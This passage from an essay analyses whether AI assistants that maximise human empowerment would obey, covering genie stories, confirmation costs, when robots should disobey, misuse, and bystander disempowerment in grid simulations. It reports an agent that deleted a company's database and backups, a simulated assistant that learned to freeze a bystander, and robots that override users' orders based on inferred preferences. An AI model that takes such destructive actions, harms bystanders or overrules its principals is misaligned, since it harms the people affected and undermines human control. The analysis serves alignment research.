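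They then trained an interface from scratch with 12 participants, who used a mouse to steer a cursor to a target. The interface rotated the direction of movement by an angle that the participants had to work out. It tried up to 30 angles with each person, with ten attempts per angle, and used the scores to choose the next angle. In under 30 minutes, it found angles that let people reach the target much faster than random ones. The rank correlation between score and performance was 0.87.

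The training usually ended at either an ordinary mouse setting or a rotation of 180 degrees, which made the cursor move in the opposite direction to the mouse. As in the tea and coffee swap, every command had the wrong result, but people could easily learn to compensate. One participant coped by imagining the opposite of the usual movement, and found a rotation of 90 degrees the hardest.

The participants' ratings also suggest that a high score does not guarantee an obedient interface. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained interface 5.83 for improving over time, compared with 3.33 for random interfaces. For responding as they expected, they rated the trained interface 4.75 and random interfaces 4.17, a difference that was not statistically significant in such a small group.

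It is not obvious why the method worked this well despite the weakness in the formula. One possible reason is that people using a bad angle sometimes got stuck at the edge of the screen. If different commands had the same effect there, confusion would have lowered the score.

In a final test, Reddy played Lunar Lander with hand gestures in front of a webcam. No gesture naturally corresponded to a particular thruster, so Reddy and the interface had to adapt to each other. After 200 games, touching the index finger to the thumb fired the right thruster, and touching the ring finger to the thumb fired the left thruster and the main engine together. No gesture fired the left thruster alone. Reddy could usually avoid crashing and sometimes landed.

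### What would make a responsive assistant obedient

With a fixed shared language, responding to every order would mean carrying it out. If the assistant has to treat "coffee" as an order for coffee, and likewise for the other drinks, only one of the 24 ways to match four orders to four drinks remains. The capacity calculation doesn't include this requirement, but it may be easy for a designer to add. An assistant trained on human writing starts with the ordinary meanings of words, and capacity alone gives it no reason to swap them.

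However, capacity is higher when synonymous orders produce different results, as in the example of the eight wordings. An assistant can often produce different results and still obey by varying details the order doesn't specify, such as the cup or the strength of the coffee. If the order specifies every detail, obedience and capacity conflict, and the designer has to prioritise the shared language over capacity.

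In *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors*, Christie, Nemlekar and Losey (2024) added conventions to the signals a machine sends to a person. In their example, a light on a self-driving car shows how aggressively it drives. Maximising information alone could produce a code in which a bright light means aggressive, a dim light means defensive and no light means something in between. They therefore trained their interfaces to follow common expectations, such as similar signals for similar messages and opposite signals for opposite messages. In a study with 15 people, participants preferred these interfaces and did better at their tasks. The expectations still don't settle whether a bright light means aggressive or defensive, so the interface has to learn that from each user's reactions.

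People may also be able to learn an arbitrary code, as the inverted mouse suggests. The best evidence on how far this learning can go comes from animals. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) let monkeys move a cursor through a decoder, a formula that converts the activity of neurons into movement. They shuffled one monkey's decoder so it no longer corresponded to arm movements. After a few days of practice, the monkey completed 94% of trials correctly.

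This learning depended on the decoder staying the same. When Ganguly and Carmena replaced a familiar decoder with a slightly different one, performance fell, then recovered quickly when they restored the old one. When they retrained the decoder every day, performance stayed more variable and the monkey's neurons did not settle into a stable pattern. A monkey could learn two fixed decoders side by side, getting 97.5% and 99% of trials correct by the fourth day.

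A capacity maximiser has no comparable reason to keep its code fixed. An assistant that swaps the signals for tea and coffee every morning gives the person 1 bit each day, the same as one that never swaps them. Salge and Polani hoped people would learn proto-gestures, but this requires the code to stay consistent over time, which maximising capacity in each state doesn't ensure. Learning by trial and error also works better for moving a cursor than for orders that people rarely give, such as to call an ambulance.

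The remaining option is to add a term for success, such as Heitzig and Potham's measure of how well people could reach many possible goals. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, such a measure falls sharply when someone rearranges the results, and it needs no assumption that confused users send erratic commands. But it does need a model of how people act when pursuing each goal. Heitzig and Potham take this model as given, including how people adapt to the robot's past actions. If the model is wrong about what people say when they want coffee, an assistant that brings them tea could still score well.

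Designers could also measure success in a system already in use. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second minimum for goal revelation from two statistics: how often people reach the goal they are pursuing, and how many possible goals an average course of events satisfies. Designers can calculate both from records of past use if someone has labelled each person's goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend this for monitoring only, because the measurement would become unreliable if an assistant were trained on it. Designers would also have to check that people succeed more often than chance, since an assistant that always avoids the person's goal also reveals information about it.

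A term for success measures something other than literal obedience. Someone who says "tea" by mistake succeeds only if they get the coffee they wanted, while a literally obedient assistant brings tea. Premise 5 leads to literal obedience only if we add the premise that the assistant's reactions match what the signals mean, either in ordinary language or in a stable code the person has learned. With that premise and no intent filter, a capacity maximiser could behave like the genie in the original objection. Without the added premise, even a careful and harmless order could have the wrong result.

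## Careless orders and mistaken signals

Suppose the designers have fixed the shared language, so that the assistant brings tea when told "tea" and opens the blinds when told "open the blinds". Premise 6 holds that this literal obedience is dangerous, and people usually support the premise with stories about magic.

### Wishes granted exactly as worded

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), applied these stories to automation. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he retold "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's tale of a talisman that grants wishes. A man wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The man wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at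 the door, and he uses his last wish to send it away.

Wiener expected similar disasters wherever people don't fully specify their purpose to a machine and can't step in once it has started. He illustrated the danger of acting too slowly with the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and doesn't know how to stop it. If the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Likewise, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. When people can't intervene in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that they have given the machine the purpose "which we really desire".

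More careful wording may not be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, illustrated this in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) with an imaginary Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. In his example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't go in. The device doesn't understand English, so you show it her photograph and set it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You could keep adding exceptions, but Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because the exceptions would have to cover her health, her state of mind, the family dog and anything else you might care about.

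The Outcome Pump is worse than a literal-minded assistant in one respect, because it pushes the stated quantity as far as possible. A capacity maximiser has no such reason to blow up the building, but it also has no reason to avoid doing so. If your only choice is whether to give the order, blowing up the building and carrying your mother to the pavement both give you 1 bit, since either result differs from leaving her inside.

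An AI assistant might know which result you want without valuing it. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky stressed that *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is about how much designers would have to get an AI to value, and does not claim that a powerful AI would fail to understand people. The same distinction applies to an AI that maximises human empowerment. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, the definition of empowerment contains no variable for the person's goal, so even an accurate prediction of that goal doesn't affect the score.

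Yudkowsky's device also has an Emergency Regret Button. The device strongly avoids any outcome in which the user presses the button, and in the story a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach it. A capacity maximiser would have a reason to keep such a button working, because someone who can undo any of four orders has five possible results instead of four, which raises their capacity from 2 bits to 2.32. However, the button is useless if the damage is irreversible or the person notices too late, as in Wiener's examples.

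The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "genie" a more technical meaning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, his genie is an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. It doesn't have to be literal-minded, and Bostrom thought it would be better if it followed the person's intentions. He suggested that it could describe its plan before acting. But the guide points out that if an AI is wrong about someone's values and doesn't know how it is wrong, it can't tell which details of a complicated plan to mention.

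Today's AI agents understand ordinary language far better than the Outcome Pump, but incomplete requests still cause trouble. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* that requests are always incomplete. If you ask a friend for coffee, they won't bring you a bag of raw beans or snatch a stranger's cup, although you ruled out neither. The proposed coefficient would measure how far an agent's actions depart from what a reasonable person would take the request to mean. In a later essay, *AIs as Modern Genies*, they describe an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April 2026 and deleted a company's database and all its backups. That agent was not designed to maximise empowerment, so the incident is evidence that literal or overzealous assistants can do real damage, but not that the capacity score makes such damage more likely.

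### Omissions, slips and signals that were never orders

In most of these stories, someone makes a deliberate wish and leaves out something they care about. An assistant that reacts to every signal can also go wrong when a person gives the wrong order by mistake or does something they never meant as an order. These errors are less common in folklore because making a wish is usually a formal act.

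Leaving details out of an order doesn't change the capacity score. Suppose an assistant can carry out each of four orders in five ways that all fit the words, but the person would accept only one of the five. "Fill the bath" might lead to a warm bath, a scalding one or a flooded floor. There are 5⁴, or 625, ways to assign a result to all four orders. If no two orders share a result, each assignment gives the person 2 bits, but only one is acceptable for all four orders. The shared language determines which kind of result goes with each order, but the assistant still chooses how to carry it out. A flood might restrict what the person can do later, but a score calculated just after the order doesn't include that.

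Slips don't affect the score because capacity is calculated from the signals a person sends, and a slip happens before that, between wanting coffee and saying "tea". Bringing tea is a perfectly reliable response to the word "tea". If the assistant sometimes guessed that the person meant coffee, this would count as noise or as merging two orders.

A designer could instead start the channel at the person's intention. Suppose someone wants one of four drinks but one time in ten names one of the other three at random. If the assistant brings whatever they name, the capacity from the drink they want to the drink they get is 1.37 bits, compared with 2 bits if they never slipped, so slips now lower the score. But this version requires a model of what people intend, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

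Effective empowerment can be higher when an assistant acts on a person's slips. Suppose someone wants tea every morning but says "coffee" by mistake one morning in ten. An assistant that brings whatever they name gives them 0.47 bits of effective empowerment, while one that correctly brings tea every morning gives them 0 bits, because the drink no longer depends on what they say.

A capacity maximiser has an incentive to react even when the person didn't mean to give an order. Suppose someone can give one of four orders or stay silent, so they have five possible results, or 2.32 bits. At the same time, they might yawn, scratch their nose, cross their legs or do none of these. An assistant that responds differently to every combination can produce 20 results, or 4.32 bits. The extra 2 bits come from reactions such as closing the blinds a little further when the person yawns.

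The definition gives some protection because empowerment is meant to count only what a person can choose to do, so a designer could reasonably leave hiccups off the list of actions. But people can also yawn or cross their legs on purpose, and the calculation covers everything they could do, deliberately or not. Switching to effective empowerment doesn't solve the problem either, because if the person does each of the three things, or none of them, equally often, the assistant still gains 2 bits by reacting.

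### The cost of asking for confirmation

People often check before acting on a strange request. Checking would catch many slips and stray signals, but it can reduce the human capacity that a capacity maximiser is trying to increase.

With four possible orders and two steps, an assistant that waits for an order to be repeated before acting reduces the capacity from 4 bits to 2.32, because the 12 sequences without a repeat all change nothing. If the assistant keeps taking orders in pairs, the loss grows with the number of steps. Over ten steps, the capacity is 11.6 bits, compared with 20 for immediate obedience.

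To see how much confirmation helps, suppose the four orders are for drinks. The person wants one drink but one time in ten names a wrong one, chosen at random. A slip at one step doesn't make a slip at another more likely.

| Assistant | Results in two steps | Capacity | Brings the wrong drink | Brings nothing yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the first order | 16 | 4 bits | 10% | 0% |
| Acts only on a repeated order | 5 | 2.32 bits | 0.3% | 18.7% |

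Asking for confirmation makes the wrong drink 30 times less likely, but the person has to start again almost one time in five. Most people would accept that trade-off for an order to wipe a hard drive but not for a cup of tea. The capacity score doesn't reflect this difference, because it includes the burden of the second step but not the mistakes that step prevents.

If the channel started at the person's intention, the calculation would include those mistakes, but acting without confirmation could still score higher. If the person wants only one drink, confirmation gives 1.59 bits and acting at once gives 1.37. But in the two steps that confirmation takes, an assistant that doesn't ask could take two separate orders, for a total of about 2.7 bits.

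Checking only the riskiest order reduces empowerment less than checking every order. If the person can also stay silent at either step, acting on every order immediately allows 25 results, or 4.64 bits. Requiring confirmation for one of the four orders leaves 17 results, or 4.09 bits, while requiring it for all four leaves only five. A designer might give up half a bit to protect the hard drive, but an assistant that only maximised empowerment would not.

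The loss disappears if the assistant asks a different question after each order and the questions count as part of the result, just as it does when refusals come with different explanations. But asking for confirmation then only equals immediate obedience, because four signals can give at most 4 bits in two steps. Heitzig and Potham give the assistant a reason to prefer asking by measuring how reliably people reach their goals, which takes their mistakes into account.

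Repeating an order also does little about omissions. Someone who hasn't thought about the bath overflowing will say "fill the bath" twice. The assistant would have to ask about the part they left out. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists the chance to ask questions, before and during a task, as one reason an AI that follows limited orders might be easier to make safe than one that acts autonomously. It adds that the AI must recognise when an order is ambiguous, but capacity gives an assistant no reason to look for ambiguity. An assistant can also ask too many questions. Schneier and Raghavan warn that an agent could get a perfect score on a test for genie-like behaviour by asking endless questions and never doing the job.

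### When inferring preferences beats obeying

An assistant could also correct mistakes without asking, using what it has learned about the person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses when this is better than obedience. The researchers wanted a self-driving car to let its owner take over if it was going too fast in the snow, but not to let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

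In one model, a person and a robot have the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. In each round, the person orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. An action's value depends on its features, such as speed or comfort, and on how much the person cares about each one. The person is more likely to order better actions but sometimes orders a worse one. The robot can use the whole history of orders to estimate what the person cares about.

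Milli and colleagues defined the autonomy advantage as the average extra value the robot obtains by using its own judgement:

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action].

A robot can do better than one that always obeys only by sometimes disobeying. "Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one, provided its model of the person is correct. It obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. People who make more mistakes gain more from the robot's judgement in the long run, although the robot takes longer to learn what they want from their orders.

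An assistant can do better by considering a person's past orders than by simply obeying each new one. Suppose someone always prefers tea or always prefers coffee, the assistant initially considers both equally likely, and the person names the right drink nine times in ten. An assistant that obeys every order brings the right drink 90% of the time. One that looks at the last three orders, including today's, and brings the drink named more often is right 97.2% of the time. Its accuracy approaches 100% as it considers more orders.

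The result can reverse if the model is wrong. Suppose the person prefers tea on most days but wants coffee after a bad night's sleep, which happens one day in five. An assistant whose model leaves out sleep will treat the coffee orders as slips and eventually bring tea every day. It is then right only 80% of the time, while the obedient assistant is still right 90% of the time. Its errors all fall on the days when the person's wishes are unusual.

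Milli and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. Robots whose models left out features disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient ones. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with the correct model, but they still did better than blindly obedient ones. This suggests that a designer who is unsure what people care about should include too many features rather than too few.

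How a robot estimates a person's preferences also affects whether it obeys. One method, maximum likelihood, chooses the preferences that best explain the orders so far. With a suitable limit on how strong those preferences can be, a robot using this method will follow a person's first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best choice. It will also act the same way if it misjudges how error-prone the person is. The theoretically best robot is not guaranteed to do either.

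Milli and colleagues used the first of these properties to detect a bad model. Their robot obeyed ten orders while checking how many it would have followed if each had been the person's first. If it would have rejected more than a few, its model was probably missing something, so it went on obeying. In simulations with missing features, this robot did better than one that always trusted its estimate, and it did just as well when no features were missing.

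This analysis mostly concerns slips. Each order in the model names a specific action, so no order leaves the method unstated. Every signal is an order from the person the robot serves, so the analysis doesn't cover the child in the car. The model also assumes that preferences stay fixed and that worse orders are less likely, which the paper acknowledges does not describe people accurately. Later researchers have begun to measure when robots should refuse. *When Robots Say No* (2025), which cites Milli and colleagues, presents a benchmark for "empathic ethical disobedience".

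### The case for literal obedience

Milli and colleagues thought robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but recommended erring on the side of obedience until the robots' models are more reliable. There are several reasons to go further and prefer an assistant that simply does what it is told.

Literal obedience leaves judgement with the person. In a model where the robot instead becomes certain of someone's preferences, it ends up following an order only when it would have chosen that action anyway. The person's orders then no longer affect what happens, so if they can act only through the robot, their empowerment has fallen to 0 bits. This is harmless while the robot is right and the person's tastes stay the same. If those tastes change, the person cannot tell the robot, because it treats every new order as a mistake. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment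 would avoid this failure, because it would have an incentive to keep responding to orders.

Wiener saw a related conflict in wanting machines to be both intelligent and subservient. He compared it to slavery in ancient Rome, where he supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their owners instead of obeying them. An assistant that can work out what someone means can also use its interpretation to overrule them.

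Literal obedience is also easier to audit. If there are four possible orders, an auditor can compare each one with its result. An assistant that interprets each order in light of the previous nine could respond differently to each of the 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible sequences of ten orders. The auditor would also need to know what the person wanted each time, and perhaps only that person knows.

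Predictability also helps people plan. Heitzig and Potham proved that, under their goal-based measure, a robot serving a perfectly rational person does at least as well, and usually better, if it commits in advance to a fixed way of behaving. The person can then choose orders knowing what the robot will do. They add that a capacity maximiser would have no reason to commit itself this way, because the capacity calculation doesn't include what people believe about the robot. Predictability is therefore a reason to design an assistant to obey, but not a reason to expect that maximising capacity will produce obedience.

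How easily people can predict a literal-minded assistant also depends on how much an order leaves open. "Turn on the lamp" almost completely determines what the assistant will do. "Get my mother out of the building" specifies a result but not how to achieve it, so someone who knows the assistant will follow the words exactly still can't tell what it will do. The case for obedience is therefore strongest for simple, reversible orders and weakens as people give assistants larger tasks, because each order leaves more for the assistant to decide.

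An assistant can defer to a person's judgement only if the person has made one. An owner who takes the wheel of a self-driving car in the snow may know something about the road that the car has not detected. A child who switches on manual driving by accident hasn't decided anything, so ignoring the switch doesn't override anyone's decision.

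## Harmful orders and harm to other people

Someone who tells an assistant to unlock a neighbour's door so that they can rob the house means exactly what they say. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, classes this as misuse, in which a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. It attributes misuse to an adversarial user and treats it separately from mistakes, in which the system causes harm without realising it, mainly because the world is complicated.

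The remedies for careless orders don't help when someone intends harm, and some make things worse. A person who wants to poison a neighbour's dog will confirm the order if asked. Considering past orders helps an assistant tell more reliably whether someone wants tea or coffee, but it would also help the assistant tell which of two poisons they want, and so make a poisoner more effective. An intent filter that only recovers what the person meant therefore offers no protection, so the assistant also has to judge whether to help.

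Knowing the person better doesn't remove the problem either. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) considers what an AI could follow instead of a person's literal words. It could follow their intentions, but they may intend something harmful. It could follow the preferences their behaviour reveals, but some people want to hurt others. It could follow what they would want if they were rational and well informed, but on David Hume's view such a person can still have cruel aims. It could promote the person's own wellbeing, but stealing might improve it. All of these options depend only on the user and leave out the victim, so Gabriel thinks an AI may also need limits on what people can direct it to do.

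*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that deliberate misuse requires an AI that reliably does what its users want. If an assistant responds to each order with the result meant for another, a criminal gets little use from it, at least until they learn which order produces which result. Correcting this mismatch makes the assistant useful to everyone, including the criminal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a tension between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse, but they don't think it is inescapable, because some ways of aligning an AI need not make misuse easier.

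### What an order does and who gives it

A capacity maximiser has no reason to treat a harmful order differently from a harmless one. Suppose a person can ask for any of 100 things or stay silent, and a refusal has the same result as silence. Refusing to empty a stranger's bank account then lowers the person's capacity by 0.014 bits, the same as refusing to make tea. If a designer required the assistant to refuse one of the 100 orders, the capacity score would be the same whichever one it refused.

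Weaver explains in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that, in Shannon's theory, a message loaded with meaning and one that is pure nonsense can be exactly equivalent as information. A rescue and a robbery can likewise be equivalent as information. The proofs by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues that separate influence from success don't address this problem, because their model contains only one robot and one human, with no third person who could be harmed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also don't claim that any of the quantities they study is a safe objective by itself.

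The score also doesn't depend on who is speaking, because the formula contains the probabilities of signals and results but not the speaker's right to give orders. If the input is whatever a household assistant's microphone picks up, a thief who can give four orders with four different results has 2 bits of empowerment, just as the owner would.

A designer can fix part of this by counting only the owner's actions as the input. Strangers' orders then become part of the surroundings, and a capacity maximiser has some reason to ignore them. Suppose one time in ten a stranger's order overrides the owner's and produces one of the other three results at random. The owner's capacity falls from 2 bits to 1.37, so the assistant scores higher by learning to recognise the owner's voice. But it could avoid that loss and still obey strangers whenever their orders don't interfere with the owner's. It would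 also obey a thief who had stolen the owner's password, if it couldn't tell their signals apart.

Even perfect recognition of the owner only determines whom an assistant obeys, and the owner may be the one planning a robbery. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them. In a Lawfare podcast about the article, Cullen O'Keefe described "AI henchmen", which are perfectly loyal to the person they act for and willing to break the law for them. Better identification makes such an agent more loyal, so developers also write rules about what an assistant must refuse, whoever asks.

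### People the assistant does not serve

An assistant can also harm people when nobody intends any harm. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences, goals and wellbeing of others. A capacity maximiser that serves one person considers only that user and treats everyone else as part of the environment, including bystanders, the people it affects but does not work for.

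*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for other people to plan their work. Suppose there are four rooms and one colleague who also needs them. If the assistant reserves two rooms for the manager and leaves two for the colleague, each has a choice of two, or 1 bit. An assistant that maximises the manager's capacity reserves all four, which gives the manager 2 bits and the colleague none.

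The colleague's loss matters to the assistant only if it later reduces the manager's own influence. Suppose the colleague might complain after the first day, and the office would then leave the manager with one room and so no choice. Over ten days, sharing the rooms gives the manager 10 bits. Taking them all gives 2 bits on the first day and another 18 over the next nine if nobody complains. The assistant therefore shares the rooms only if the chance of a complaint is above about 56%. It would leave two rooms for a senior colleague who would certainly complain but none for an intern who wouldn't dare, although either would lose 1 bit without the rooms.

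### Defining bystander disempowerment

Yang and colleagues measure what a bystander loses by comparing two assistants in the same surroundings. One is the trained assistant, with policy π. The other is a reference assistant, with policy π₀, which in their experiments acts at random. For each assistant, they add up the bystander's effective empowerment over time:

J(π) = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(A; S′ | sₜ),

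where A is the bystander's next few actions, S′ the state after those actions and γ the discount factor. Bystander disempowerment is then

D = J(π₀) − J(π).

If D is positive, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander relative to the reference. The assistant doesn't have to intend this or even know that the bystander exists.

A person can lose empowerment even if they can still end up in all the same places. Suppose a bystander can choose between two corridors, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment. An assistant then starts closing one of the corridors at random each time they approach. The bystander still ends up in each corridor about half the time, but their choice no longer affects which one, so they have 0 bits.

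Whether an assistant disempowers a bystander also depends on the baseline used for comparison. A bystander might have 1.5 bits of empowerment with an assistant that stands still, 1.2 with one that moves at random, and 1.3 with a trained assistant. The trained assistant then disempowers the bystander compared with the stationary assistant but empowers them compared with the random one. A random assistant sometimes blocks people by accident, so it may be an easy baseline to beat.

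Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. They define a local tradeoff as an action that, compared with what the reference assistant would do in the same state, raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant chooses such actions than the reference would, added up over time with discounting. Let ε be the most that all other differences between the two assistants could give back to the bystander. Their Theorem 4.3 states that the trained assistant disempowers the bystander if

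η × δ > ε.

For example, suppose the trained assistant chooses such actions five more times, and the bystander loses at least 0.4 bits each time, or at least 2 bits in total. If everything else gives back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off.

The theorem amounts to little more than the fact that a bystander loses overall if their losses exceed their gains. The proof doesn't use the user's gain, though that gain explains why an assistant trained to empower the user would choose these actions. The theorem is more informative when combined with a special case that Yang and colleagues call a bottleneck. If an assistant can close a passage in a way that helps the user and leaves the bystander with fewer reachable places, closing it is a local tradeoff. A designer could look for such passages before installing an assistant. The theorem doesn't predict how common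 they are, so Yang and colleagues ran simulations.

### Boxes, corridors and a freeze button

The Disempower-Grid test suite consists of small grids with walls and movable boxes. In the main experiments, each grid was five squares by five and contained a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant. The two simulated people used a standard route-finding algorithm to walk to their goals. Each time one of them reached a goal, they scored a point and got a new goal elsewhere. Neither person's points depended on the other's, so they had no built-in reason to compete.

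In some conditions, the assistant had a body and could push or pull the boxes next to it. In others, it had no body and could move any box on the grid. In one condition, it could also briefly freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each condition and measured empowerment three steps ahead.

The researchers compared assistants that maximised the user's effective empowerment with assistants that used goal inference, meaning they tried to help the user reach a particular goal. In the 2026 revision of the paper, a bystander was disempowered in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the condition and the assistant's objective.

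| Assistant's objective | Layouts with disempowerment, across conditions | When the assistant could freeze the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| User's empowerment | 27–56% | 27% |
| User's goal | 49–96% | 96% |

An earlier version gave the range as 27–56%, which matches the results for empowerment alone. The wider range changes the conclusion. Bystanders can lose influence whenever an assistant works for only one person, and in these grids they lost it more often when the assistant pursued the user's goal. This counts against replacing empowerment with goal inference to protect bystanders.

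Among the goal-inference assistants, those with the freeze button had the highest rate of disempowerment, but among the empowerment assistants they had the lowest. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving an assistant more abilities doesn't always make it more harmful to bystanders, and that the objective matters a great deal. The difference may be because a bystander anywhere on the route to a goal can get in the user's way, while only a bystander within a few steps affects the user's empowerment. But the 27% figure doesn't mean that an empowerment maximiser won't use the button. In a hand-designed layout from an earlier version of the paper, an assistant whose only objective was the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander, and it used the button more as training went on. The percentages also count only how many layouts showed a loss, not how large the losses were.

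In another hand-designed layout, the assistant harms the bystander needlessly. The user starts trapped in a corner, and the assistant pushes a box aside to make room. The box then blocks a corridor that the bystander needs. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped out of the way without touching the box. The assistant could also have pulled the box back later, but it had no reason to. When the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less and disempowered the bystander about as much.

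Several features of the design limit how far these percentages apply to homes and offices. The program that generated the layouts looked for places where boxes could trap the user at the start and put the remaining boxes away from the bystander's path, so the user had a lot to gain and the bystander had a lot to lose. The simulated people also never learned from experience. A real bystander might complain, take another route or ask the user to move the box, and a real user might be embarrassed and agree. Yang and colleagues chose fixed behaviour to isolate the assistant's effect, and acknowledge that real people may adapt. Influence in the grids meant only influence over where a person ended up standing, which leaves out most of what people in an office can do to each other.

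The experiments also provide little evidence about obedience, because of how the program estimated empowerment. It tried each possible first move for a person, then moved that person at random for the remaining two steps. It moved everyone else at random throughout, including the assistant. An assistant could therefore raise the user's score by clearing space around them, but got no credit for responding to the user's actions. Premise 1, that the assistant's reactions are part of the channel, is true of the paper's definition but not of this estimate. None of the simulated users gave an order or wished anyone harm, so the results concern side effects, not misuse.

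### Adding other people's empowerment

The obvious reply is to include bystanders in the objective. With a weight of 1 on the user and w on the bystander, the assistant would maximise

user's empowerment + w × bystander's empowerment.

Suppose an order would give the user 2 more bits of empowerment and take 1 bit from the bystander. Carrying it out changes the weighted total by 2 − w, so the assistant obeys if w is below 2 and refuses if w is above 2. The designer has to decide how much the bystander's influence counts relative to the user's, because information theory doesn't determine w.

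The weight w also means that the assistant gains by responding to the bystander's signals. Suppose the user and the bystander can each choose among four orders, but the assistant can obey only one person. Being obeyed is worth 2 bits to either of them. Obeying the user adds 2 to the total, while obeying the bystander adds 2w.

| Weight on the bystander | Change in the total from the harmful order | Does the assistant carry it out? | Whose orders does it follow if it must choose? |
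|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | Yes | The user's |
| 0.1 | +1.9 | Yes | The user's |
| 1 | +1 | Yes | Either person's |
| 2 | 0 | Either way | The bystander's |
| 3 | −1 | No | The bystander's |

In this example, no weight makes the assistant refuse the harmful order and still put its own user first. A small weight can still prevent needless harm. With w at 0.1, the assistant would step aside instead of pushing the box into the corridor, since the user gains equally either way. The difficulty arises only when the two people's interests conflict.

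A designer could keep the assistant from serving bystanders as well as its user by subtracting bystanders' losses and giving no credit for their gains. With a weight of 3 on losses, the assistant would refuse the harmful order and still follow its user. But someone would have to decide what counts as a loss, and that decision can matter a lot, as the choice of reference assistant showed. The assistant would also need to know who might be affected and what each of them can do, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

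Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally, on 110 variations of a single layout. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106, the assistant with equal weights increased the bystander's empowerment 52% of the time and had no significant effect on it the rest of the time. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer than with the assistant that served only the user. The researchers leave open whether this is a good trade, because it depends on whose interests the assistant should serve.

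They credit the approach to van der Heiden and colleagues, whose joint empowerment is instead calculated for the group as a whole. The sum measures each person's empowerment separately, but it can still be high while one person has none. A bystander who goes from 16 options to eight loses 1 bit, and so does one who goes from two options to one, so a plain sum treats the losses as equal even though the second person has no choice left. Heitzig and Potham use an aggregate that gives extra protection to people with little power, so that another person's gains can't make up for some of the most serious losses.

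The number of people affected also matters. Suppose the assistant weights everyone's empowerment equally, and a user orders it to arrange a loud but legal party. If the party gives the user 2 bits of empowerment and takes 0.03 bits from each of 100 neighbours, the total falls by 1 bit, so the assistant refuses. If only 50 neighbours could hear the party, the total would rise by 0.5 bits and the assistant would go ahead.

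Even with more people in the sum, the assistant still doesn't know what an order is for. Reading someone's diary aloud may leave them with as many options as before, so the sum doesn't count it as a loss. The sum also includes the empowerment of people who are doing wrong. Suppose an unlocked door gives a burglar 2 bits of empowerment and takes 1 bit from the householder. With equal weights, the assistant leaves the door unlocked. A designer could give the burglar a weight of zero, but the assistant would then have to know who has a right to be in the house.

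## Whether looking further ahead makes the assistant refuse

Some orders harm the person who gives them. Someone who told an assistant to wipe all their files, give away their house or never listen to them again would have less influence if it obeyed. An assistant that looks far enough ahead might refuse such orders, because carrying them out lowers the person's later empowerment. That would conflict with Premise 4, that a capacity maximiser reacts to every signal.

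### An order that ends all later influence

Suppose a person gives an assistant one of four orders at each step. Each of the first three has a different result and leaves the person able to give further orders. Once the assistant carries out the fourth, nothing the person does makes any difference again. One assistant obeys all four orders. Another refuses the fourth and carries out the first instead.

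Suppose also that every sequence of orders has one fixed result, and that the designers calculate capacity once, at the start, over the whole trajectory. Over three steps, the refusing assistant allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 trajectories, or 4.75 bits. The obedient assistant allows the same 27, plus nine in which the person gives the fatal order at the third step, three at the second and one at the first. That makes 40 trajectories, or 5.32 bits.

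A longer horizon doesn't favour refusal. Obedience allows every trajectory that refusal allows, plus the ones that include the fatal order, so it scores higher at every horizon. Its lead grows from 0.42 bits at one step to 0.57 at three, and levels off at about 0.58.

Losing all later influence reduces capacity so little here because capacity is highest when all 40 trajectories are equally likely. Someone who behaved that way would give the fatal order at the first step only one time in 40, but a real person might give it on the first day.

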